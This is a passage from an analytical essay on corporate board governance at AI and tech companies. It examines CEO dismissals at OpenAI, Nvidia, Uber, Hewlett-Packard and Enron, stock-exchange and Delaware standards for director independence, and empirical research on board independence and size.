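The fourth premise concerns what a board does before it dismisses a chief executive. OpenAI's directors may have tried private persuasion for a long time, but they did not hear Altman's response before dismissing him, and employees had apparently seen no milder public step. If staff have never heard of a warning or a review, a dismissal is likely to look arbitrary to them, even when the directors have been worried for years.

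### Hewlett-Packard and Uber

Hewlett-Packard's 2006 crisis started with leaks to the press. Patricia Dunn, the non-executive chair, wanted to know which director was talking to reporters. Investigators working for the company obtained the phone records of directors and journalists by impersonating them. At a meeting in May, the directors learned that George Keyworth was the source of one leak, and a majority asked him to resign. He refused, and another director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest at the investigation. The public didn't learn why Perkins had resigned until September, and Dunn and Keyworth then left the board too.

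The Hewlett-Packard case supports the third premise, because most directors did not know how the investigators were working and so could not stop a method that later led to criminal charges. It weakens the first premise, since the board had about ten directors and the dispute did not depend on a new majority. Contrary to the second premise, Perkins spoke up despite being in the minority. The fourth hardly applies, because nobody was trying to dismiss the chief executive, Mark Hurd.

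Uber's board tried a milder measure first. In June 2017 it adopted the recommendations of an outside law firm that had reviewed the company's workplace culture, and the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, went on leave. About a week later, five large investors sent a letter demanding that he resign. He did so within a day, although he and his allies reportedly controlled a majority of the shareholders' votes. One of the five investors was the venture capital firm Benchmark, whose partner Bill Gurley sat on Uber's board and had reportedly pressed Kalanick to change for some time.

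Uber is therefore evidence against three of the premises. Shareholders applied the decisive pressure, not a new board majority, at least one director had apparently spoken up, and the board had used a lesser sanction. However, the investors prepared their letter in secret and had no successor ready. A committee of executives ran Uber for about two months, and more than a thousand employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return. Kalanick kept his seat on the board, where the dispute continued. In August Benchmark sued him over his right to fill additional seats, and in September he filled two of them without warning.

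### Nvidia's eleven days

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, and ran it for 33 years. On 8 November 2026, Nvidia expressed confidence in Huang and announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Two days later, according to Nvidia, the independent directors hired a former federal prosecutor and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. Huang resigned on 12 November.

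*Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) describes the reports as concerning affairs, including one with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese asset. Huang disputes that she was one. He had denied allegations of infidelity for weeks and fought to keep his job, according to Bloomberg's *Whatever. I don't care* (2026), so his resignation was probably not entirely voluntary. Nvidia gave no reason when it announced the resignation. It made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and said it was starting to search for a permanent one.

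On 17 November the board's new chairman, Harvey Jones, finally gave investors a reason. *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (Kahl, 2026) quotes him as citing "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". Jones added that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", but five days later it voted to reinstate him.

The Nvidia case counts against the first premise. Nvidia had ten directors besides Huang, and *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that they were unanimous both when they accepted the resignation and when they reversed that decision. Nobody left and no faction gained a majority. The second premise is harder to judge, because the vote would be unanimous whether the directors agreed or the doubters kept quiet.

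Pressure on the board from outside then increased. The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* describes shareholders, thousands of employees and many Silicon Valley figures calling for Huang's return. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply. The Business Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reports that President Trump dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang. Trump called his own intervention "very important". Huang owns only a few percent of Nvidia's shares, so he came back without voting control.

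The Nvidia case supports part of the third premise. The directors made both decisions before their own investigation had finished, and they left senior managers unprepared. However, they did not build their case in secret, since the press had already reported much of it. Raw Story's *Nvidia's own execs were kept in the dark* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that top executives did not learn of the reinstatement until the last minute.

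The fourth premise also has some support, because the board had a less drastic option. *What Comes Next for NVIDIA* (Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques, 2026) lists three choices: removing Huang, forcing him to take a leave of absence, or letting him off. A leave of absence would have suited an unfinished investigation better than a permanent departure did, and the board could have ended the leave without contradicting itself.

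Experts disagree about whether the reversal was a failure. In *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Kahn, 2026), Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said that a board's job is to create long-term value for shareholders and that the market's reaction suggested this board had done so. Nvidia's shares were up about 34% at midday after the announcement. Linda Ford, who heads a professional institute for governance specialists, pointed out that the board had not developed a succession plan and said boards struggle to hold their position when a company is built around one person.

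A jump of that size may well mean that reinstating Huang was the best choice available on 22 November, but it also indicates how dependent on him the directors had let the company become. Petrone (2026) describes the consequence in *Jensen Huang was gone for 11 days*: "A CEO nobody can replace is a CEO nobody can refuse." This problem is worse for a company with a safety mission than for Nvidia, because the mission may require the board to refuse something that raises the share price.

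### Enron's quiet failure

Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, had about fifteen directors, nearly all from outside the company. They let its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, run partnerships that did business with Enron, an obvious conflict of interest, and relied on controls that did not work. When a US Senate subcommittee investigated in 2002, the directors described their relations as harmonious and could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had cast a dissenting vote.

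Enron's directors may have kept doubts to themselves, as the second premise predicts, or they may not have had any. Either way, the company collapsed without a boardroom fight. A board can avoid sudden disputes by never confronting its executives, so a lack of disputes is a poor measure of success. OpenAI's directors at least noticed something that worried them and tried to act on it.

Across the five companies, the third premise holds up best and the first worst. All five are famous failures, so they can show that larger boards also have sudden crises, but not how often small boards have them. The statistical studies of board size mostly measure company performance, so they help little here. The voting arithmetic is still correct, but it probably explains the timing at OpenAI better than why the dismissal went so badly.

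### Making disagreement visible earlier

A board that replaces departing directors within a few months is less likely to acquire a new majority by accident. But whoever fills a seat may decide the next close vote, and both sides know it, which is probably why OpenAI's directors could not agree on anyone. A deadline would help if an outside body filled the seat once the deadline passed, although whoever controls that body would gain power over the board, and a hurried search may produce a friend of the chief executive. A rule against dismissing the chief executive while several seats are empty would be worse, because it would give the chief executive a reason to keep them empty.

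If board terms are staggered so that only a third of the seats come up for election each year, nobody can replace the whole board at once. This would not have helped OpenAI much, because Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd resigned, which staggered terms do not prevent. Staggered terms also make it slower to replace directors who are doing a bad job.

A board needs someone, such as an independent chair or lead director, to receive complaints about the chief executive and put them on the agenda. OpenAI's chairman, Brockman, was the subject of a critical memo, so the other directors bypassed him. An independent chair could have raised the same concerns openly months earlier. The record elsewhere is mixed. Nvidia had a lead independent director, Stephen Neal, but no chair until Huang resigned, and at Hewlett-Packard the independent chair oversaw the secret investigation. The role also creates a second centre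 of power, and a chair who dislikes the chief executive can do a lot of damage.

In a regular review, someone would interview senior managers in confidence each year, and the independent directors would then meet without the chief executive. Directors with doubts could express them without calling a special meeting, and would quickly find out whether others agreed. A review in late 2022 might have brought Murati's complaints to the board while it still had nine members. Such reviews take up executives' time and easily become a formality. Managers may also fear that the chief executive will work out who said what, particularly in a small team.

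A board can impose graded sanctions, such as a written warning, an outside review, a requirement that a second executive confirm what the chief executive reports, removal of the chief executive's board seat, or paid leave. Each gives the chief executive a chance to improve, and if the board discloses it, staff and investors learn that something is wrong. The main drawback is a period of weak leadership in which the chief executive can organise supporters or quit. Uber's experience suggests that a leave of absence can also be very short if investors have already lost patience.

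### A procedure for dismissing a chief executive

Some disagreements will still end in dismissal. Taking the following steps in order would address most of what went wrong at OpenAI, though each step has a drawback.

1. **Hire independent counsel.** The lawyers should not depend on the chief executive for other work. LegalTech News notes that Delaware courts look favourably on boards that consult competent, independent advisers when judging whether they met their duty of care. It also recommends bankers and public relations experts, who deal with crises far more often than any director does and can anticipate how staff and investors will respond. All of them charge fees, and each is one more person who could leak.

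2. **Check the facts.** Directors or their lawyers should speak to first-hand witnesses and read whole conversations instead of selected screenshots. WilmerHale spent three months on its review, but a board does not need that much before acting. Interviewing the handful of people named in Sutskever's memo might have taken a few days.

3. **Let the chief executive answer.** The directors should put the main allegations to the chief executive and listen to the reply before they vote. This could expose witnesses to retaliation, so they may have to withhold some names.

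4. **Secure a successor.** An interim chief executive should know the evidence and be willing to defend the decision to staff. Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman and was then first in line for his job, which gave her a conflict of interest as well as an awkward position. A succession plan, agreed in calmer times, reduces this problem without removing it, because a named successor still gains from a dismissal and the chief executive may come to see that person as a rival.

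5. **Prepare the explanation.** Staff, investors and the public need a consistent account with as many documented examples as the directors can safely disclose. Detailed accusations can lead to a defamation suit and identify witnesses. They also make it more embarrassing to change course later, as Nvidia's board discovered after Jones's statement.

6. **Vote, then tell people quickly.** The largest partners and the staff should hear from directors in person within hours. OpenAI announced its decision on a Friday afternoon. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor whom MacLellan interviewed, said this denied employees the conversations that might have reassured them.

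None of these steps gives a board support it lacks. LegalTech News warns against confusing legal control with actual power, and a board that has followed the whole procedure may still find that the staff prefer the chief executive. But it would at least know this before the vote and could settle for a lesser sanction.

### Can a board afford to give notice?

One objection is that a powerful chief executive who hears about the plan will block it. He can lobby wavering directors, pressure witnesses or push for the removal of his critics. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman for this reason. The objection is stronger at Meta and SpaceX, where the chief executive controls the shareholders' votes.

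Even limited consultation risks a leak. If each person the directors told had a 5% chance of alerting Altman, independently of the others, telling ten people would have given him about a 40% chance of finding out. Directors who have not yet secured a majority therefore have good reason to tell few people.

However, secrecy only protects the vote, and in both cases the board got its decision through but could not make it last. Altman learned of his dismissal too late to prevent it, but he was back within five days. Huang's supporters did most of their visible work after he had resigned. At OpenAI, secrecy contributed to the failure by leaving the directors with a thin case and few allies. Pozner thought OpenAI's board may have made the right decision but undermined its own goals by carrying it out poorly.

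Delaware law gives directors some room to tell a chief executive about allegations without announcing a vote in advance. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors need not receive the agenda of a regular board meeting beforehand. A board could therefore present its evidence to the chief executive at such a meeting, hear the response and vote the same day, though an unprepared response is less useful than a prepared one.

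Suspension is probably the better option once a majority is secure. The four OpenAI directors could have placed Altman on paid leave at short notice, told him and the staff what they were investigating, and set a date for a decision. They could then have interviewed everyone they needed to, because a leak would no longer have mattered. They could also have barred changes to the board's membership until the investigation ended, which would have protected Toner.

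If the directors had suspended Altman, he would still have had time to organise his supporters, and employees might still have threatened to leave. But they would have had less reason to do so while his return was possible, and the directors could have reinstated him without giving up their own seats. Suspension does not solve the problem for directors who lack a majority or face a controlling shareholder. They need protection from removal before a dispute starts, and no procedure they adopt during the dispute can fully replace it.

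## What makes a director independent

Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, whom he called OpenAI's independent directors. None of them worked for the company, so Altman could not fire them or cut their pay. Yet the day after Altman's dismissal, Loeber questioned the independence of all three. D'Angelo was developing an AI product that partly competed with OpenAI's, and Toner and McCauley both advised a research centre whose main funder had links to Anthropic.

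An independent director is usually defined as someone with no ties to the company or its executives that could sway their judgment. The test varies by rulebook, and many tests leave out ties to rivals. People who disagree about whether a director is independent often have different ties in mind, so Sutskever and Loeber could both be right. It helps to ask who the director should be independent of.

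### Independent of whom?

An independent director is usually one who is independent of the company's executives. Directors who depend on the chief executive for a salary or a contract are badly placed to set the chief executive's pay or to dismiss them.

A director's ties to investors matter much more at a company with a public mission than at an ordinary company, where the board is supposed to serve the shareholders. At a company with a public mission, a director with a large stake could lose a lot of money by voting to hold back a profitable model. In 2019 Reid Hoffman was one of OpenAI's non-employee directors while his charitable foundation was one of its investors (OpenAI, 2019), so he was independent of the executives but less clearly independent of the investors.

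A director with ties to a rival may gain when the company does badly. Holden Karnofsky, founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. According to Loeber, he resigned because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. He did not work for OpenAI, but he would have had a conflict of interest when voting on how it should compete with his wife's company.

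Directors may also feel loyal to whoever chose them, or want that person to reappoint them. This tie is the hardest to avoid, because somebody has to choose every director.

A company may not be independent even if its board is independent in all these ways. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, calls Microsoft a "powerful investor-supplier" that, together with the staff, got Altman reinstated. Checking each director's ties would not have revealed Microsoft's influence.

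### The stock exchange rules

The New York Stock Exchange, in its rulebook, NYSE (2026), requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. It expects them to improve oversight, a claim that researchers have tested many times. The board must first determine that a director has no "material relationship" with the company. Some ties then rule a director out whatever the board thinks:

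- The director worked for the company in the past three years, or a close relative was one of its executive officers.
- The director or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of the past three years, not counting board fees and some other payments.
- The director or a close relative has certain ties to the company's auditor.
- The director or a close relative was an executive at a business whose pay committee included one of the company's current executives, in the past three years.
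- The director works for a business that paid the company, or received from it, more than $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue in any of the past three years, whichever is greater. The same applies if a close relative is an executive there.

Close relatives include in-laws and anyone who shares the director's home, apart from domestic employees. Friends do not count as close relatives. The NYSE does not treat even a large shareholding as disqualifying in itself, because its stated concern is "independence from management". A venture capitalist who owns a tenth of an AI company can therefore be an independent director of it.

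Donations are also outside the payment limit. An AI company could give a director's research institute $5 million a year, and the director could still count as independent if the board judged the relationship immaterial. The company would have to disclose large gifts if the director were an executive of the institute. The exclusion of donations matters in AI safety because many of the experts whom a board might recruit work for nonprofits that need donations.

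Nasdaq's rules are similar, but its payment limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is greater. A director can therefore be independent under one exchange's rules but not the other's. Suppose an AI company has revenue of $20 billion, and the chief executive of one of its business partners sits on its board.

| Business relationship | NYSE limit per year | Nasdaq limit per year |
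|---|---|---|
| A software firm with revenue of $100 million pays the AI company | $2 million | $1 billion |
| The AI company pays the same software firm | $2 million | $5 million |
| A bank with revenue of $20 billion pays the AI company | $400 million | $1 billion |

If the software firm spends $5 million a year on the AI company's models, its chief executive fails the NYSE test but easily passes Nasdaq's. The NYSE's answer seems better here, since the firm may depend heavily on those models. But a large customer could spend a great deal on AI before its chief executive failed either test. Banks can be customers of this kind, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI named David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to its boards in July 2026.

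The three-year look-back period is also fairly short. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback while at OpenAI, left in 2021 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. His old job would not disqualify him under either exchange's rules. Allowing this seems sensible, because former employees know where to look for problems. However, they may also still have friends at the company and own shares in it.

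The main weakness of the rules is that the board judges its own members. Directors have to decide whether a colleague's relationship with the company is material, and they will probably keep working with that colleague afterward.

### The exemption for controlled companies

If one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors, the NYSE does not require a majority of independent directors. It also drops the requirement that only independent directors sit on the committees that nominate directors and set executives' pay. The company must disclose that it is using the exemption, and it still needs at least three independent directors for its audit committee. Nasdaq has a similar exemption.

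The exemption makes sense when the controlling shareholder is not an executive, because someone with most of the votes can supervise the executives directly. It makes much less sense at Meta or SpaceX, where the controlling shareholder is the chief executive, because independence from management is hardest to achieve in that situation.

OpenAI is considering a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company, so that company would probably qualify for the exemption. Its board's independence would then depend mostly on OpenAI's own promises. The campaign group Not For Private Gain tracks safeguards at OpenAI, including a commitment to a majority-independent board.

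Anthropic is harder to classify. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors and the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes for the other three, so neither clearly holds most of the voting power. Even without an exemption, both exchanges give a newly listed company a year to reach an independent majority.

### Delaware's case-by-case approach

Delaware judges consider whether a director could decide a particular matter impartially, so the same director can be independent for one vote and not for another. The matter is often whether to sue a colleague or approve a deal with one. Judges have traditionally looked well beyond the stock exchanges' independence tests, but a Delaware law passed in 2025 gives those tests more weight in some of these disputes.

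A friendship can compromise a director's independence if it is close enough. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), shareholders argued that directors of Martha Stewart's media company were too friendly with her to consider suing her. The Delaware Supreme Court held that being friends and moving in the same social circles was not enough to cast doubt on their independence. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), however, a director of the games company Zynga co-owned a private plane with its founder, Mark Pincus. The court inferred that they were unusually close friends and doubted that she could judge him impartially.

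*In re Oracle* (2003) went further. The software company Oracle had appointed a committee of two Stanford professors to investigate insider trading claims against some of its directors. One of the accused was also a Stanford professor, and others were donors to the university. The two investigators had no financial reason to favor the accused, but the judge was not satisfied that they were independent, because people also care about their colleagues and institutions. The result differed from *Beam* partly because the committee had to prove its own independence, whereas the shareholders in *Beam* had to give reasons to doubt the directors' independence.

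This approach lets a judge consider ties that no checklist would include. But nobody knows whether a director is independent until the judge has ruled, so it offers limited help to a company deciding whom to appoint.

### OpenAI's equity test

OpenAI's 2019 rule was almost the reverse of the NYSE's. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the for-profit partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Fan and Nguyen quote a later version, in which OpenAI stated that its independent directors "do not hold equity in OpenAI". A large investor could count as independent under the NYSE's rule but not under this later version.

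OpenAI's rule suits a company that worries about putting profit ahead of its mission, but holding no shares isn't enough to make a director independent. Altman was the chief executive, and he held no shares directly either, only a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund. People can also profit from a company without owning any of it. Weiss (2026) argues that caps on investors' profits often fail because investors may have strategic goals or benefit indirectly. Directors may have similar interests. One whose business relies on OpenAI's models may care more about what it pays for them than about OpenAI's share price.

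OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company's current description of its board, lists ten independent directors plus Altman but does not define independence or mention directors' shareholdings. According to Fan and Nguyen, when OpenAI replaced most of its board in November 2023, the new directors were independent only in that they were not employees.

### Adam D'Angelo and Poe

D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, a service that gives users access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI. Loeber thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he started working on Poe, since Hoffman had left over less direct conflicts.

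The case against D'Angelo's independence is that Poe and ChatGPT compete for the same users, and a director learns about products before they launch. On 6 November 2023, eleven days before Altman's dismissal, OpenAI announced a tool for building custom chatbots, something Poe already offered. D'Angelo may therefore have had a business reason to want OpenAI to slow down.

In D'Angelo's defence, Poe needs good models to sell access to, and a collapse of OpenAI could have hurt Quora. Fan and Nguyen note that he has described Poe as more of a collaborator than a competitor. But being a customer is also a tie, because a customer has reason to stay on good terms with the executives. Whether D'Angelo would pass the NYSE test depends on how much Quora pays OpenAI.

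His interests gave him reasons to vote both for and against Altman, so they are weak evidence of why he voted as he did. They are a much better reason to keep him out of decisions about chatbots or the prices OpenAI charges companies like Quora.

### Bret Taylor and Sierra

Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, a start-up that builds AI agents for customer service and does business with OpenAI. He has an interest in the price and quality of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could compete with Sierra by selling similar agents. A start-up whose product runs on AI models can easily pay one supplier more than 2% of its revenue, so Taylor might fail the NYSE test.

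The way Taylor joined the board raises a separate doubt about his independence. The employees who wanted Altman back in November 2023 suggested Taylor by name as a new independent director, and he then helped oversee the review of Altman's dismissal.

There is also a good case that Taylor is independent. Sierra can buy models from OpenAI's rivals, which makes it less dependent on Altman's goodwill. Taylor has also stood up to a powerful executive before, as chair of Twitter's board when it sued Elon Musk in 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company. The staff's support for Taylor doesn't show that he had promised them anything.

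Taylor's business ties seem manageable if he stays out of decisions that affect Sierra. His role as chair is a harder problem, because he influences which subjects reach the board even if he leaves the room for a particular vote.

### Helen Toner and Anthropic

Toner's reported connection to Anthropic was indirect. She used to work at Open Philanthropy, whose founder, Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her to take over his seat. When OpenAI's lawyer raised these links in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had only a "vague knowledge" of Toner's association with Open Philanthropy.

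Toner's critics can point to several weak signs that she favoured Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. She praised Anthropic in print while she was an OpenAI director, and Sutskever remembered her as the director most supportive of a merger with it, though she disputes his account. She and McCauley made up a third of the board, and Loeber argued that their shared role at the research centre made their votes too predictable. Fan and Nguyen add that both had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

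However, nothing in these accounts shows that Toner had a job, shares or a relative at Anthropic. She would pass the NYSE's specific tests, which do not count payments involving a director's former employer. A reader replying to Loeber pointed out that Open Philanthropy's right to a seat had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended her but not imposed her. Her views on safety are weak evidence of bias, because a nonprofit's directors are supposed to care about its mission.

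The second side has the stronger argument about the dismissal. Toner was probably more independent of Altman than most directors in the industry are of their chief executives, and her link to Anthropic was through a former employer and its founder's wife. A merger vote would have been different, because Anthropic would have been the other party, and she should at least have disclosed the connection. But Loeber has a point about predictable votes, because two directors who reason alike add less to a board than two who do not, even if neither has a conflict of interest.

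### A director whom the founders chose

Delaware courts do not treat directors as biased merely because a controlling shareholder picked them. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the state's Supreme Court noted that this is the usual way to become a director. If it disqualified people, few directors at founder-led companies would be independent.

The question of independence also applies to the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors, because Anthropic chose the first trustees. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined the trust in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He has a career and a reputation outside Anthropic, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company, so he can oppose the founders at little risk to himself.

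Founders who want a friendly board can appoint strangers who already agree with them, and tests for ties will not identify these directors. Suppose a founder interviews twenty qualified strangers and picks the one who most admires the company's strategy. That person has no job, shares, relatives or friends at the company and would pass every test above, but may still almost never disagree with the founder.

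The power to remove directors may matter even more than the power to choose them. If the founders can remove a director, that director has a reason to please them at every vote. A director with a secure term can change their mind about the founders after seeing how the founders behave.

### Expertise, time and willingness to dissent

Directors need expertise as well as independence. The NYSE requires every member of an audit committee to understand finance or learn it within a reasonable time, and at least one member to have expertise in accounting or financial management. It has no similar requirement for AI, so a board could meet all the exchange's independence rules without having anyone who can judge an AI safety test.

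In 2023, OpenAI employees wrote to the board that its directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". The employees were not neutral, since they wanted Altman back. But their main complaint was about the directors' ability, and the directors' independence would not have addressed that complaint.

In AI, expertise and independence often conflict. People who understand the most capable models have usually worked for one of the few companies that build them, or run a business that depends on them, as D'Angelo and Taylor do. Someone from outside the field is easier to clear of conflicts but has to rely more on the executives' explanations.

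Lack of time is a similar problem, because outside directors usually have another job and the most sought-after ones often sit on several boards. Vélez and Vince each run a large bank, and Nicole Seligman was on three other public companies' boards when she joined OpenAI's. Sutskever testified that he did not think Toner attended every board meeting in person, and he could not confirm whether McCauley did. He also found it hard to assess how well the two knew OpenAI's operations. The NYSE's rule on directors' time is very weak. It requires a board to check whether a director has enough time if that director serves on more than three public companies' audit committees.

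Willingness to dissent is the hardest part of independence to assess in advance. Directors may value the pay, prestige or access to important people, and those who often object may not get another term. Fan and Nguyen say that independent directors at start-ups play a secondary role to founders and investors, which may make objecting feel pointless.

A record of dissent does not prove that a director is independent either. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a director of an ice cream company had once voted against its chief executive on a governance question. The Delaware Supreme Court still doubted that he could fairly decide whether to sue that chief executive, because he owed his career to the chief executive's family.

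The effectiveness of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will depend heavily on its members' willingness to say no. The committee can require safety changes and halt a model's release, but 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, warns that it may lack the will to use these powers. Christiano's joining the committee in September 2026 is a promising sign. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He has closer past ties to OpenAI than many outside directors, yet he criticised it publicly when he joined, although voting to delay a model that his colleagues want to release would be a harder test.

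## What studies find about board independence and size

Economists have studied thousands of companies to test whether independent directors improve oversight, with mixed results. Early studies found no link between independence and profit. Later ones suggest that independent directors help some companies and harm others, and that it matters a lot who chose them.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

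Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, studied large American companies, mostly in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They measured independence as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders, so a ten-person board with seven independent directors and two insiders would score 50%. Companies with higher scores did not perform better over the long term. Companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped.

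A comparison of boards can give the wrong answer if low profits lead companies to appoint outsiders, a problem called reverse causation. Suppose 100 companies earn 10% on their assets and have boards that are half independent. Fifty of them then lose a major customer. Their shareholders demand better oversight, so these companies appoint outsiders until 70% of their directors are independent. Two years later, their profits have partly recovered, as they would have under the old boards.

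| | Independent directors at the end | Profit at the start | Profit in the bad year | Profit two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lucky companies | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 unlucky companies | 70% | 10% | 4% | 6% |

The new directors have no effect in this example, but a researcher who compares the two groups at the end will find that companies with more independent boards earn four percentage points less. Another researcher, who follows only the unlucky companies after the bad year, will find that profits rose two points once the outsiders arrived. Even if the outsiders had added one point to profits, the first comparison would still make them look harmful.

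A company's success also affects the makeup of its board. Using data from 1920 to 2011, Graham, Kim and Leary found in *CEO-Board Dynamics* that boards become more independent when the chief executive changes and less independent the longer the new one stays. The overall effect of tenure was small, but the decline is steeper after good performance, perhaps because successful chief executives have more say over who joins the board. This pattern would make boards with many insiders look better for performance than they are.

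The same problem would affect any comparison of AI companies. OpenAI appointed several new outside directors after its 2023 crisis, so a naive study might link outside directors to turmoil.

### Companies that had to change their boards

One way to avoid reverse causation is to study companies that were required to change their boards. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which required audit committees to be fully independent. The NYSE and Nasdaq then introduced their rules on independent majorities. Many companies already met these requirements. Researchers can therefore compare the change in outcomes at the other companies with the change at the compliant ones over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, cancels out.

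Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used these rules to study performance. They found that adding outside directors improved performance where outsiders could easily learn about the company, and worsened it where this was hard. An earlier draft (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) covered 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. It measured how hard a company was to learn about by how many financial analysts followed it, how wrong their profit forecasts were and how much they disagreed.

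In the draft's estimates, raising the share of outsiders by one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies) increased the return on assets by 1.6 percentage points where information was easy to obtain and reduced it by 2.2 points where information was hard to obtain. The average effect was about zero, which could explain why Bhagat and Black found no effect. The estimates are large for a change in board membership, and the published ones may differ, so the direction of the results deserves more weight than their size.

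In *Some evidence on boards*, a short overview of the research, Ferri (2016) cited the 2010 paper as causal evidence that independence raises a company's value. That claim seems too strong, because the paper found harm at some companies.

The rule changes were also an imperfect experiment. Kay and Vojtech (2015) point out in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes* that the affected companies had kept their non-independent boards while others were moving towards independence. The affected companies may have had good reasons for this, or powerful chief executives, and either could affect their later performance.

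Some companies complied without replacing anyone, because their existing directors counted as independent under the new definition. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes a study that used these companies as a placebo group. If the placebo group changed as much as companies that brought in new directors, the new directors were probably not the cause.

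### Dismissing the chief executive

Profits depend on much more than the board, but the board itself decides whether to dismiss the chief executive. Researchers therefore often measure how much more likely a dismissal becomes when the company does badly. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2019) measured this for 1,231 listed companies from 1996 to 2009, matching companies that did not yet meet the new listing rules in 2001 with similar ones that already did.

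Before the rules took effect, a fall in stock performance from better than three quarters of the sample to worse than three quarters raised the chance of a forced chief executive departure by only 1.5 percentage points at companies without an independent majority. Once the rules took effect, the increase was 2.4 points larger, after allowing for the change at compliant companies. The effect more than doubled, but a chief executive with poor results was still very likely to keep the job.

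Guo and Masulis also studied the nominating committee, the group of directors that proposes candidates for the board. Making this committee fully independent increased the response to poor performance by 2 points, from a base of 1.7. The response increased even at companies whose boards already had an independent majority, and it increased more where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Making the audit or pay committee independent had no significant effect on dismissals.

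The finding on nominations casts doubt on some earlier research. About 95% of companies without a majority of independent directors also lacked an independent nominating committee, so studies that did not account for the committee may have attributed some of its effect to the board's overall independence.

More dismissals do not necessarily mean better oversight. A board that fired its chief executive after every bad year would score very well on Guo and Masulis's measure. Fisman et al. (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, warn that boards can make mistakes when shareholders heavily influence the decision to dismiss a chief executive. They cite earlier research in which boards blamed chief executives for results beyond their control.

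### Co-opted directors

A co-opted director is one who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) argue in *Co-opted Boards* that such directors may feel loyal to the chief executive even if they pass every formal test of independence. They studied data from 1996 to 2010 on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American firms. On average, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% were co-opted.

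Co-opted directors are those who joined the board after the chief executive took office. A rise of one standard deviation in their share of the board, about 32 percentage points, weakened the link between poor stock returns and the chief executive's dismissal by almost two thirds. It was also associated with about 7% more pay for the chief executive, or roughly $345,000 a year. The share of independent directors had no significant effect on the link between returns and dismissal. Independent directors seemed to make a difference only if they had been on the board before the chief executive arrived.

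Companies often describe a dismissal as voluntary, so Coles and colleagues counted every chief executive's departure before the age of 60 as forced. This measure is crude because it includes someone who left at 55 for a better job and leaves out someone the board sacked at 62.

The same estimates link co-option with more forced departures overall, which is surprising if co-opted directors protect the chief executive. One possible reason is that co-option starts near zero under each new chief executive and tends to peak just before that person leaves. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that dismissals at co-opted boards follow the share price less closely.

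The findings of Coles and colleagues are also in some tension with those of Guo and Masulis. Companies that had to add independent directors after 2002 usually did so under a sitting chief executive, so the new directors counted as co-opted. Coles and colleagues would expect this to weaken oversight, but Guo and Masulis found that oversight became stricter. The two results may be compatible, because the listing rules also gave independent directors control over nominations. A director who joined in 2005 may therefore have owed the chief executive less than one who joined in 1999, which a measure based only on joining dates doesn't capture. Many of the chief executives had also left by 2009, and the directors who outlasted them no longer counted as co-opted.

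Helen Toner is a counterexample to any strict version of the theory. She joined OpenAI's board in 2021, two years after Altman became chief executive, and still voted to dismiss him.

### Social ties

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, tested whether a shared background weakens oversight. Their sample was the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, from 1996 to 2005. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, describes the five kinds of tie they counted between a director and the chief executive:

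- attending the same university, with birth dates no more than three years apart
- serving in the military
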